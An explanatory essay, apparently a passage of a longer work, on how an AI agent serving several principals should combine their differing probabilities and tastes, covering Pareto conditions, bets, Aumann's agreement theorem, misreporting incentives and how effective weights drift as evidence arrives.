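Kurata and Nakamura ask when an agent can use a single probability and still satisfy their dual condition for common-taste acts. If France considers 10% to 30% plausible and Britain 40% to 60%, the agent can use any probability between 30% and 40%. If France's range is instead 10% to 50%, no single probability works, because both governments may be undecided about the same choice, and the agent would then have to be undecided too. So overlapping ranges help an agent satisfy the robust principle but can prevent it from having the single probability that would let it rank everything.

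The simplest rule is to keep the existing arrangement unless a change passes the test, but the result then depends on what the existing arrangement is. If Alice and Bob's robot has always shared the cake, dividing it by colour fails the no-betting test, so the robot keeps sharing. If the robot has always divided the cake by colour, neither owner wants to switch to sharing, so it keeps dividing by colour.

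## Is the agent carrying out a contract or judging what is good for its principals?

Alice and Bob's robot might divide the cake by colour because they told it to, or because it judged that doing so would make them better off. The first reason is much easier to defend than the second, and part of the disagreement among the four views comes from confusing the two reasons.

Mongin finds three ideas behind the appeal of the Pareto principle: that people have a right to decide for themselves, that satisfying their tastes is good, and that raising everybody's welfare is good. The principle itself is about preferences and is not the same as any of these ideas.

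Deciding on something differs from preferring it. In Mongin's example, voters elect a president unanimously, although some voted tactically and preferred another candidate. Their decision makes the election legitimate, but the Pareto principle doesn't apply, because they had no shared preference. Conversely, Alice and Bob may both prefer to divide the cake by colour without ever having decided to do so.

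Tastes do little to support the bet, since liking cake gives Alice no reason to gamble on its colour. Mongin takes more seriously the idea that an option is better if it brings everyone more welfare. The bet fails that test because one person always ends up with no cake, and if the two held the same belief, they would never both prefer the bet to sharing. So the best support for the bet is their right to decide.

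### Two questions that both sides can answer

Critch and Russell ask which policy the principals would agree to in a contract before the agent exists, while Mongin, like Gilboa and colleagues, asks what an outside observer should judge to be better. Because these are different questions, their answers can differ without conflicting. For example, a notary can draw up a bet without expecting it to do the parties any good, and a friend can think the bet is foolish but still believe that nobody should stop it.

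Gilboa and colleagues say they are not taking a stance on policy. They want to correct one argument for free markets, that only complete and free markets are sure to produce Pareto-efficient results. If some Pareto improvements are just bets, that argument needs a qualification, but it doesn't follow that the state should ban the bets. Mongin thinks agreement for conflicting reasons is probably a problem for democratic decisions, but doesn't call into question the people's right to make them.

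There may be little left to argue about when competent adults have signed an agreement about their own affairs. The main disagreement is about agents whose principals have not signed one.

### Principals who never negotiated

Designers often have to choose an agent's default behaviour for people who have never met. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build products on its models and the end users as Claude's principals. It wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". This favours letting users decide for themselves, but it doesn't settle what Claude should do for two users who have made no joint decision.

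Research on shared AI agents mostly takes the terms of the contract as given. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within limits set by rules about authority and privacy. Someone outside the model supplies the weights. In one test, a chief executive's order to halt development overrides an engineer's request to continue. Yang and colleagues warn that this ranking applies only to the test, and that real authority should come from ownership, delegation and consent. *Harness-MU* (2026) also weights users by rank in an organisation.

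Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work, and their formula does not account for disagreement about probabilities. Even explicit rules are hard for current models to follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol became less accurate at carrying out instructions when users' requests conflicted, falling from 94.2% to 86.8%.

A supporter of the contract reading could say that the agent should do whatever its principals would have signed, but this gives up the best defence of the bet. In Machina's story, the mother can tell Benjamin that he had his chance. A robot that divides the cake by colour without asking can tell Bob only that he would have taken the chance if offered it. What Bob would have signed also depends on how the bargaining would have gone, and on whether hearing Alice's opinion would have changed his mind.

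It therefore seems better for a designer to leave such bets out until the principals ask for them. The principals then have to ask, but the opposite default exposes them to losses they never accepted. The agent should still invest principal 1's savings when principal 1 tells it to, because principal 1 has actually decided what to do with their own money.

Leaving out bets doesn't settle everything. In the earlier example, principal 1 expects the project to succeed with probability 0.6 and principal 2 with probability 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that uses each principal's own beliefs values the project at 5.48 and backs it over the safe option, which is worth 5. An agent that averages the two probabilities equally values the project at 0.45 × 8.4 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 4.22 and takes the safe option. The principals want different things here, so there is no agreement to respect, and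 without a contract the designer has to decide whose beliefs to use.

### What happens if the agent refuses

A robot that refuses to bet on its principals' behalf can't always stop them from betting with each other. Suppose the robot insists on splitting the cake equally between Alice and Bob. They can agree beforehand that whoever is wrong about the colour will hand over their half, which leaves them exactly where the colour-dependent policy would have.

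This works because half a cake is easy to hand over. It isn't easy to hand over influence over a powerful AI system, so two nations that want a bet their shared system won't settle may prefer to have a system each. Critch points out that if the parties would rather build their own, the shared system will never exist, so the question of whose values it ought to serve is moot. Hard bargaining can also lead the parties to stop negotiating and build their own systems. Besides the race between nations, he and Russell consider office software controlled by a team, robots controlled by a family, and a security system shared by several companies.

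This threat can matter even to a designer who cares only about results. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a robot, and the two robots would fight over the cake. The winning robot would save cake worth 24 to its owner, and the other owner would get nothing. Alice and Bob are each about 92% sure that their own robot would win, so each expects 22.

| | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total utility whatever happens |
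|---|---|---|---|
| Shared robot that always splits the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Shared robot that divides it by colour | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Separate robots | 22 | 22 | 24 |

Alice and Bob would turn down a robot that always splits the cake and buy separate robots instead, but they would accept one that divides the cake by colour. The designer should therefore offer the robot that divides by colour, even though always splitting gives the highest total. The designer has this reason only if Alice and Bob can really go elsewhere.

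Giving each principal a separate agent also has problems. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers agents that must stay loyal to one principal while someone with opposed interests pressures or flatters them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when they shared one. This held in all four test environments, though a team lead or clearer instructions could often close the gap. They did not test users with different beliefs.

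### Outside options and the initial weights

A principal's outside option is what they could get without an agreement. It matters because Pareto optimality alone doesn't rule out a policy that ignores one principal.

Suppose Alice could expect 20 without a shared robot, and Bob could expect 5. Of the five optimal policies without coin tosses, only two give both people at least their outside option. One gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is worth 27 to each. The other gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and splits it between them if it is green, which is worth 29 to her and 18 to him. Some coin tosses between policies would also be acceptable.

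Outside options therefore narrow the range of policies but don't determine which one to choose. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. Dividing by colour gives (27 − 20) × (27 − 5) = 154, and the other policy gives (29 − 20) × (18 − 5) = 117, so Nash's rule selects dividing by colour.

If Alice's outside option improves to 26, the products become 1 × 22 = 22 and 3 × 13 = 39. The rule now chooses the policy that favours her with 97% probability and the original policy with 3%. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to about 18, even though nobody's beliefs or tastes have changed and Alice would still gain from the original policy.

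This is a reasonable prediction about bargaining, since people with good alternatives can hold out for more, but it is hard to defend as a judgement about what is good for Alice and Bob. Bob's interests don't matter less because he has worse alternatives. A designer can learn from a bargain which weights the parties will accept, but needs a separate argument that those weights are fair, as was the case with Harsanyi's weights.

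### Losses that consent does not cover

Two people can consent to a risk for themselves but not for everybody else. Duffie defends the right of consenting adults to bet, but makes an exception for bets that harm third parties, such as speculation that makes a major financial firm more likely to fail. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl would go much further by having an agency, as Duffie describes it, approve a financial product only if people were likely to use it more for hedging than for speculation.

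The exception could be very large in the case that worries Critch. If two nations share a powerful AI system, every other country is a third party. A bet over which of the two will control the system might suit both nations but put everyone else at risk.

A principal may also be unable to bear a total loss. Consent offers some protection, because such a person has a reason to refuse. Suppose getting no cake is worth −200 to Bob, because he has nothing else to eat. If he is 90% sure that the cake is green, he values the colour-dependent policy at 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7 and prefers to share. But if he is 99% sure, he values it at 27.7 and accepts. If the chance of green is really 50%, the policy is worth −85 to him.

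So the protection fails when someone is badly overconfident, which is when they need it most. A designer can guarantee each principal a minimum, but this will block some bets that both of them want, and so violate the ex ante Pareto principle. The law already limits consent in this way. Mongin quotes Paul Samuelson's observation that even sane adults may not sell themselves in order to consume more now. Duffie is open to special rules for people with gambling addictions.

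### Why principals might lie

The contract also has to get its beliefs and utilities from somewhere. If the robot simply asks, Alice can gain by lying.

Suppose the robot gives Alice and Bob equal initial weights and follows the policy that is Pareto optimal for the beliefs they report. Alice is 90% sure of red but says 50%, while Bob honestly says 10%. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies her utilities by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and his by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving her the whole cake scores 7.5 and sharing scores 6, so she gets it all, as before. If the cake is green, the multipliers are 0.25 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob. Sharing scores 14 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 13.5, so they share.

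Alice has kept the whole red cake and gained half of the green one. By her true beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob can use the same trick.

| Reported chance of red | If red | If green | Alice really expects | Bob really expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 90%, Bob 10% (both honest) | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |
| Alice 50%, Bob 10% | Alice gets the cake | They share | 29 | 18 |
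| Alice 90%, Bob 50% | They share | Bob gets the cake | 18 | 29 |
| Both 50% | They share | They share | 20 | 20 |

Each person does better by reporting 50%, whichever of these reports the other makes. If both report 50%, neither can gain by switching to any other report, and the bet that made the contract attractive disappears. The robot then shares the cake, just as it would if it refused to settle bets at all.

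Choosing the policy in a different way doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to misreport. Under Sprumont's product rule with equal exponents, Alice still raises her true expectation, to 28.5, by reporting 50%. With fixed weights, she could also exaggerate her utilities. Multiplying them all by five has the same effect as raising her initial weight from 1/2 to 5/6, which again gets her 29. Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 would stop this, but it wouldn't stop her from misreporting her beliefs.

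Critch adds that principals may exaggerate their outside options. If Alice's outside option in the earlier example were really 20, she would gain almost 2 under Nash's rule by claiming it was 26, and Bob would lose almost 9. Critch leaves the problem open and suggests starting from the economic literature on making honesty worthwhile.

An agent that averages beliefs has the same problem. It needs an average probability of about 0.55 to back the project, and honest reports of 0.6 and 0.3 give it 0.45. If principal 1 reports 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.6 and the agent goes ahead. Principal 2 can cancel this by reporting zero, but the average then has little to do with what either of them believes.

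The no-betting test is less exposed to lying because it doesn't rely on reported beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues count this as a practical advantage. But the test does rely on the principals' utilities, and the principals may lie about those.

Some rules give principals no reason to lie, but they are crude. *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* identifies the rules under which nobody ever gains by misstating their beliefs or values, and which choose the act everyone considers best whenever there is one. It shows that if all acts are available, such a rule must pick some principal's favourite outcome in every state, though not always the same principal's. *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, an earlier version, reaches the same conclusion for rules whose outcome is Pareto efficient in every state.

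When Alice and Bob each want the whole cake, neither ranks sharing first, so a rule of this kind would never divide it. One such rule lets Alice choose the outcome if the cake is red and Bob choose if it is green, whatever they say they believe. Given their actual beliefs, this rule is worth 27 to each. If Alice expected green and Bob expected red, it would be worth only 3 to each, and both would prefer to share.

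## Does the disagreement come from evidence or from different starting points?

Even if Alice and Bob report their beliefs honestly, the robot can misuse what they tell it. Alice might report that she is 90% sure the cake is red because the baker told her, or because she has always expected cakes to be red. The report is the same in both cases, but she has evidence to share with Bob and the robot only if the baker told her.

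### Two white balls

Mongin uses an urn to show how badly an agent can go wrong when its principals have different evidence. Suppose 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without showing the other. Everyone, including the agent, knows the proportions and the procedure. Let E be the event that both people drew the same colour.

Someone who draws a black ball gives E a probability of 99%, because the other person almost certainly drew black too. Someone who draws a white ball gives E only 1%, because E then requires the other person to have drawn white as well. If both people privately tell the agent that E has a 1% chance, the agent can infer that both drew white, and therefore that E is certain.

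An agent that averages the two reports gets 1%, whatever weights it uses. Suppose it must choose between a bet that pays both people if the total is odd and one that pays both if it is even. Both people prefer the bet on odd, and their agreement is not spurious, because they agree about the prize and the probabilities. The restricted Pareto condition of 2004 leads to averaging, and an averaging agent that wants both people to win picks the bet on odd, which is certain to lose.

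Mongin's own narrower restriction, which requires people to rank both probabilities and outcomes in the same way, fails for the same reason. If winning is worth 1 to everyone and losing is worth 0, the expected utility of a bet is the probability of winning. So an expected-utility agent that follows its principals when they agree about such bets must also follow them when they agree about which event is more likely.

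Some of the other views fail here too. An agent that uses each person's own beliefs also bets on odd, since each expects to win with probability 0.99. The no-betting test approves a switch from even to odd, because both people want it and a single belief would justify it for both. An agent with its own probabilities does better, because before hearing anything it gives E a probability of 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98 and so bets on even. But it would be foolish to ignore the two reports, which raise that probability to 1. Mongin notes that this undermines a supposed advantage of the ex post approach, that the agent doesn't need to know what people prefer beforehand.

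Two people both draw white only once in ten thousand times, but milder versions of this example are common. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people who toss a coin of unknown bias and start out thinking every bias equally likely. Someone who sees one head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If each person has privately seen one head, both report 2/3 and the average is 2/3, but the two heads together support 3/4. An average always lies within the range of the reported beliefs, while the belief that the combined evidence supports often lies outside it.

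The reports also don't show how much evidence each person has. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail reports 2/3, as does someone who has seen a single head. If the person with four tosses is paired with someone who has seen one tail and reports 1/3, an equal average of their reports is 0.5, but the right figure for their combined three heads and two tails is 4/7, or about 0.57.

The urn problem disappears once the two people hear each other's reports. Each then infers that the other drew white, and both raise their probability for E from 1% to 100%, so averaging is harmless. One exchange is enough here, but Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is an example in which agreement still misleads the agent.

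### Why people who start alike cannot agree to disagree

Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either saw any evidence, and each has updated on private information by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

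In the proof, it is common knowledge that the first person gives the event a probability of q₁ and the second gives it q₂. The first person would therefore give it q₁ in every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, so the average over those situations, weighted by the prior, is q₁. The same reasoning gives q₂ for the second person. Both calculations average the same prior over the same situations, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

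Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's example, a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and two people judge the probability that it is in box 1 or box 4. The first person learns only whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and so always says 1/2. The second person learns only whether it is in box 4. The prize is in box 1, so the second person rules out box 4 and says 1/3.

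They disagree even though each can work out the other's figure in advance. The second person still thinks the prize could be in box 3, in which case the first person would not know whether the second would say 1/3 or 1. When they talk, the second person announces 1/3, which rules out box 4. If the prize were in box 3, the first person would now drop to 0. The first person instead repeats 1/2, and this unchanged answer lets the second person rule out box 3 and move to 1/2 as well.

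Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* examines several that the proof uses but the theorem's usual statement omits. For example, the shared prior must be common knowledge, and so must the fact that both people update on it in the standard way. Real principals will rarely know this much about each other.

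The assumption of a common prior comes from Harsanyi, who argued in the 1960s that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admits that his theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other's opinions do keep disagreeing, though this may also be because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. He also draws a distinction that matters for an agent with several principals. Reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are in effect exchanging information, but not if the differences in their priors are innate.

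### Someone else's willingness to bet

If Bob is eager to bet against Alice, she should ask what he knows. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example that fits the oil bet between Ann and Bill, in which Ann gives expensive oil a 2/3 chance and Bill gives it 1/3. Suppose both start with the same probabilities for the price of oil and for a signal numbered from 1 to 5:

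| Signal | Oil is expensive | Oil is not expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann can tell only whether the signal is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Bill can tell only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". The signal is 3, so Ann gives expensive oil a chance of 0.20/0.30 = 2/3 and Bill gives it 0.10/0.30 = 1/3. Both therefore expect to gain from an even bet.

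But if the signal were 1, Bill would know it and refuse, since oil would then have an 80% chance of being expensive. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Bill accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if she sees 5. Bill can work this out, so if he sees "4 or 5" and Ann accepts, he knows the signal is 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse. The bet can then take place only when the signal is 3. The chance of expensive oil is then exactly 50%, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn the bet down.

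Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem proves that this is general. It assumes that nobody enjoys risk and that, before the private information arrives, no remaining trade would benefit everyone. It also assumes that people agree on how likely each signal is given the facts they care about, and that when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everybody accepts it. Under these conditions, nobody expects to gain by trading on private information. If everyone strictly dislikes risk, they do not trade at all.

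The theorem allows people to start with different views of the facts themselves. If Alice and Bob start with different probabilities for a red cake, they will want to bet on the colour, and the theorem applies only after they have done so. Whatever each then learns privately gives them no reason to bet again. Careful reasoning therefore rules out bets based only on private evidence, but not necessarily those based on different starting points.

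Common knowledge does not solve the Pareto principle's problem when the principals start from different priors. Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, apply the principle only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers the same act. Even this restricted principle, combined with a monotonicity condition, implies that the principals share a prior over the smallest event that is common knowledge among them.

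### Trading information for weight

The policy theorem assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge between them, an assumption that Critch and Russell call critical. By Aumann's theorem, principals who also shared a prior would then have identical beliefs. The policy theorem therefore adds something to Harsanyi's only if the principals have different priors or if one of Aumann's other assumptions fails, for instance because they don't trust each other's reasoning.

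The bet looks much worse if the assumption is false. Suppose Alice and Bob both started at 50%. Alice has evidence that is nine times as likely if the cake is red, and Bob has separate evidence that is nine times as likely if it is green. Each is now 90% sure, and each values the colour-dependent policy at 27. But the two pieces of evidence cancel out when combined, so the policy is worth only 15 to each, compared with 20 for sharing.

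Critch recognises that if Alice knows Bob has made observations that she hasn't, she will want access to them and might give up some of her weight in return. In the earlier example, principal 1 expects the project to succeed with probability 0.6. Suppose principal 2 owns a test, not yet run, that would show whether it will succeed. Without the test, the agent backs the project and principal 1 expects 6. With it, the agent can back the project if it will succeed and otherwise take the safe option, so principal 1 expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Principal 1 could let their weight fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and still expect 8.

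The test also raises principal 2's expected payoff from 3.4 to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, so principal 2 has a reason to run it without getting anything in return. But principal 2 can still demand more weight in later decisions. If principal 2 has already seen the result, it is harder to agree on how much weight the result is worth. Principal 2 prefers the safe option in any case and would gladly reveal bad news, so staying silent, or offering to trade the result for more weight, suggests that the project will succeed.

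Critch also suggests that each principal could state how their final belief would depend on the other's. The agent would then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. For example, suppose Alice will settle halfway between her original 90% and Bob's final probability of red, and Bob will settle halfway between his original 10% and Alice's final probability. The only consistent pair is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. Neither is then more than two thirds sure of winning, so both prefer to share the cake.

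Critch points out that the method does not always give a single answer. If Alice and Bob would each adopt the other's final belief, every shared probability is stable, and the method gives no basis for choosing one. The method also doesn't distinguish between people who move because they have learned something and people who move because they like to compromise. The halfway rule gives 63% and 37% even if properly combining the evidence would give different probabilities.

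### Agreement that shared evidence would undo

Pivato and Tchouante object that restricted Pareto can force an agent to do what everyone would reject after pooling their information. In their example, the truth lies in a central region or in one of three outer ones. Two principals and the agent each learn privately that it lies either in the centre or in one outer region, a different one for each of them. All three now give the centre a probability of 1/4.

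One act gives both principals a good outcome unless the truth lies in the centre, and a second act does so only if the truth lies in the centre. Each principal thinks the first act has a 3/4 chance of succeeding, so both prefer it. Because the principals and the agent agree on the odds, restricted Pareto requires the agent to prefer the first act too. But any two of the three pieces of information together show that the truth lies in the centre, so the first act is certain to fail.

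Before the private information arrived, the principals gave the centre probabilities of 1/8 and 1/10, and the agent gave it 1/6. Restricted Pareto did not apply to these acts then, and came to apply only because people learned different things. Pivato and Tchouante, following Mongin and Pivato, call this "complementary ignorance".

They add that an agent rarely has an excuse for the mistake. To know which odds its principals agree on, it must know their beliefs in some detail, so it can see which regions each has ruled out and combine the information itself. Averaging hides this information, because a region that one principal knows to be impossible still gets a positive probability from the other.

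Multiplying beliefs, as Dietrich's rule does, keeps the probability of such regions at zero and would find the right answer here. It would also solve the urn problem if the agent multiplied the principals' beliefs about all four combinations of draws. But for the two people who each saw one head, multiplying with exponents that sum to one still gives 2/3 instead of 3/4, just as averaging does.

Pivato and Tchouante instead rely on bets whose odds hardly depend on people's beliefs, such as bets on a distant decimal digit of a quantity. Suppose one person thinks a quantity between 0 and 1 is probably high, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero, and another thinks it is probably low, with the reverse density. The first person gives the first decimal digit a 45% chance of being even, and the second gives it a 55% chance. For the second digit, the chances are 49.5% and 50.5%,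 and they get closer to 50% with each further digit.

Private evidence makes little difference to such bets. If the first person learns that the quantity is above 0.5, their estimate of the chance of an even second digit rises only from 49.5% to 49.7%. For a broad class of beliefs, what people learn has no effect in the limit, so different evidence cannot create a misleading agreement.

Agreement on such bets determines only the form of the agent's utilities, so Pivato and Tchouante propose a separate condition for its beliefs. This condition applies to acts with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. When everyone maximises expected utility, it again leads to averaging the principals' beliefs. The bets on the urn are acts of this kind, so an agent whose principals have private evidence should adopt the condition on utilities but not the one on beliefs.

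### What to do in each case

If the principals have different evidence, the agent should combine it before applying any of the four views. Principals who start with the same prior probabilities and share all their evidence end up with the same probabilities, which resolves most of the dispute between the views. An agent with its own probabilities then has no reason to depart from the shared ones unless it knows something the principals don't, although it may still overrule them out of concern for equality.

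Sometimes the agent has to act before the principals can pool their evidence. Supporters of the first view should then leave out bets that the missing evidence might explain. Supporters of separate averaging and of the third view should have the agent treat reported beliefs as data about what each person has seen. The losing bet on the urn passes all of the fourth view's tests, so under that view the agent also has to ask whether the principals would still agree if they heard each other's reasons.

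If the principals differ only in their starting points, neither has evidence the other lacks, and the case for the first view is strongest. Averaging their priors is then a compromise between people, which must be defended as fair rather than accurate. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's claim about rational belief will reply that at least one principal must be unreasonable, which gives supporters of the third and fourth views a reason to distrust the bet. But supporters of the third view must still explain why the agent's starting point is better than anyone else's.

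To tell the two cases apart, the agent can ask each principal for their evidence and show it to the others. Principal 1 gives the project odds of 3 to 2 (a probability of 0.6), and principal 2 gives it 3 to 7 (0.3). Suppose principal 1 has seen a trial result that is 3.5 times as likely if the project will succeed as if it will fail. That result would explain the whole gap, because multiplying odds of 3 to 7 by 3.5 gives 3 to 2. If principal 2 sees the result and moves from 0.3 to 0.6, the disagreement came from evidence. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent should then back the project, which it refused when it averaged the original beliefs equally.

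If principal 2 already knew about the trial, or sees it and barely changes their belief, the agent should ask both principals how likely such a result would be if the project were going to fail. If they agree on that but still disagree about the project, this suggests that they have different priors. Often the disagreement has more than one source, and a prior may rest on experience that the principal can no longer list.

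People who can't share their evidence can still exchange opinions several times. Aumann mentions the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see how the others answered, and revise. Convergence suggests that they had different evidence, though people also converge to please each other. Lasting disagreement is harder to interpret, because people can ignore evidence they find unpleasant, as Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann. Critch and Russell's theorem would still apply, because it requires only a persistent disagreement that the agent cannot mediate. But there is less reason to honour a bet if the disagreement behind it persists only because one side refuses to consider the evidence.

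Two nations that share an AI system may refuse to show each other their intelligence reports. If both trust the system, it could take the evidence in confidence and announce only a combined estimate, provided neither side withholds evidence that hurts its case. Otherwise, the agent has to act without knowing whether the disagreement comes from evidence or from different starting points, and either choice could be a mistake. If Alice and Bob's evidence cancels out, dividing the cake by colour leaves each of them 5 worse off than sharing it. If they had different starting points, refusing to divide it by colour leaves each of them 7 worse off by their own estimates.

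## Will the agreement hold as evidence comes in?

A bet on the colour of one cake is settled when the robot looks at the cake. An agent that works for its principals for years keeps settling bets, because each observation multiplies the ratio of the principals' effective weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. A principal who accepted an equal share of influence at the start can end up with almost none, and may then want to leave the agreement.

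### How fast the weights move

Suppose the agent makes *n* independent observations, and the true distribution behind each of them is q. Principal 1 is certain that the distribution is p₁, and principal 2 is certain that it is p₂. The ratio of their effective weights after the observations is

R = (w₁/w₂) × [p₁(x₁)/p₂(x₁)] × … × [p₁(xₙ)/p₂(xₙ)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each observation adds log[p₁(x)/p₂(x)]. On average this is

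Σ q(x)·log[p₁(x)/p₂(x)] = D(q, p₂) − D(q, p₁), where D(q, p) = Σ q(x)·log[q(x)/p(x)].

D(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p predicts outcomes drawn from q. It is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. After *n* observations, the expected logarithm of the ratio has therefore grown by *n* times the difference between the two principals' divergences from the truth.

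For example, principal 1 says that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, which is true, and principal 2 says 50%. Each head multiplies the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 0.0201, per toss. The ratio therefore typically grows by a factor of about 7.5 after 100 tosses and over 20,000 after 500. If the principals start with equal weights, principal 1's weight is typically about 0.88 after 100 tosses and 0.99996 after 500.

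Early on, principal 2 can be ahead by luck despite being wrong. This happens if 55 or fewer of the first 100 tosses are heads, which has a chance of about 18%. After 500 tosses, the chance that principal 2 is ahead falls to about 1%.

Before the tosses, both principals expect to gain. Principal 1 expects the ratio to move in their favor by the factor of 7.5, and principal 2, who thinks the coin is fair, expects it to move the other way by a factor of about 7.7 in 100 tosses. Over a long enough run, each is almost certain that they will end up with nearly all the weight. Each gives up influence only in cases they consider next to impossible, so each expects to lose almost nothing.

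If a principal gives zero probability to something that then happens, their weight immediately drops to zero, because one factor in the product is zero. It stays at zero however well they predict later events. If both principals gave zero probability to what happened, both terms in the agent's objective are zero. Any action then satisfies the condition that the agent maximize this objective, as Critch and Russell note for the single-agent version. A real agent would need some other rule for events that none of its principals thought possible.

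### Principals who keep learning

The principals in the coin example never change their minds about the coin. Most people would be unsure at first how often it lands heads and would learn from the tosses. When principals learn this way, the weights behave quite differently.

Suppose principal 1 initially considers every rate of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Principal 2 thinks low rates more likely, with a probability density that falls in a straight line from 2 at a rate of 0 to 0 at a rate of 1. If the true rate is 0.6, both come to predict 60% heads as the tosses accumulate, and the ratio of their weights settles. In the limit, that ratio has changed by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, the ratio of their initial densities at the true rate. Weights that start equal therefore end up at about 0.56 for principal 1 and 0.44 for principal 2.

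*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds the same pattern in simulated markets. Two traders who learn by Bayes' rule always coexist if both their priors include the true distribution. A trader whose prior covers only a few possibilities, none of them correct, may do well at first but eventually vanishes.

A principal who learns still loses ground to one who had less to learn. The table shows the factor by which a principal who knows the true rate from the start gains on each of two others if exactly 60% of the tosses are heads.

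| The other principal | 100 tosses | 500 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the rate is 50% | 7.5 | About 24,000 | About 10⁸⁷ |
| Starts with every rate equally likely | 8 | 18 | 81 |

After 100 tosses, the open-minded principal has lost slightly more weight than the one who is certain of the wrong answer. The open-minded principal then loses weight very slowly, but never quite stops. By 500 tosses, this principal also predicts 60% heads, so nearly all of the lost weight comes from earlier mistakes. The effective weights therefore reflect how well each principal has predicted since the start, which can be a poor guide to who predicts better now.

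### Two goals on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues ran the policy in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. They gave the grid two kinds of goal, one for each principal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move goes where the agent intends. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The agent always knows where it is, so it learns only whether its moves succeed.

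Desai and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy and first ran it on a grid where moves never fail. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight moves without a failure, and it turned downwards towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight moves a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of the weights had shifted in principal 1's favour by a factor of about 6.

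They then ran the same policy on slippery ice, where the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero immediately and the agent headed for goal 2. A clean move, by contrast, only reduces principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's by a fifth. Even on slippery ice, eight clean moves in a row would happen about 17% of the time, and the agent would then turn towards goal 1 although principal 2 was right.

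Desai and colleagues worried that parties who expect little more from the agent "may be tempted to end cooperation", so they also estimated how much reward the losing principal would still expect as the run went on. At each point along the agent's route, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world that principal believes in and averaged the rewards. Principal 2's estimate stayed high until the ninth frame and fell sharply when the agent turned. Principal 1's estimate collapsed after the first slip.

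This early toy demonstration confirms that software can compute such a policy and that the policy settles bets as the theorem predicts, but the losing principal could not intervene. No larger experiment of the same kind seems to have followed.

### Why the loser cannot renegotiate

At every point, the policy maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities at the current effective weights, so the loser cannot propose a change to the rest of it that would also benefit the winner. After the robot sees a red cake, Bob would rather share it, but that would reduce Alice's utility by 10. He can get more only by breaking the agreement, which remains Pareto optimal even though he now wants to break it.

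A loser who still trusts their own beliefs may choose to stay. Suppose the robot divides a new cake after every coin toss, starting from equal weights. It shares the cakes until one principal has more than twice the other's weight, then gives that principal every cake while that lead lasts. On an average run, principal 1 reaches that point after about 35 tosses. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, principal 2 is getting nothing, but still thinks the coin is fair and the extra heads were luck. If principal 2 could leave and take half of every later cake, they would expect to do better by staying only if about 375 or more cakes remained. A principal who stays for this reason will probably be disappointed, because the coin favours heads.

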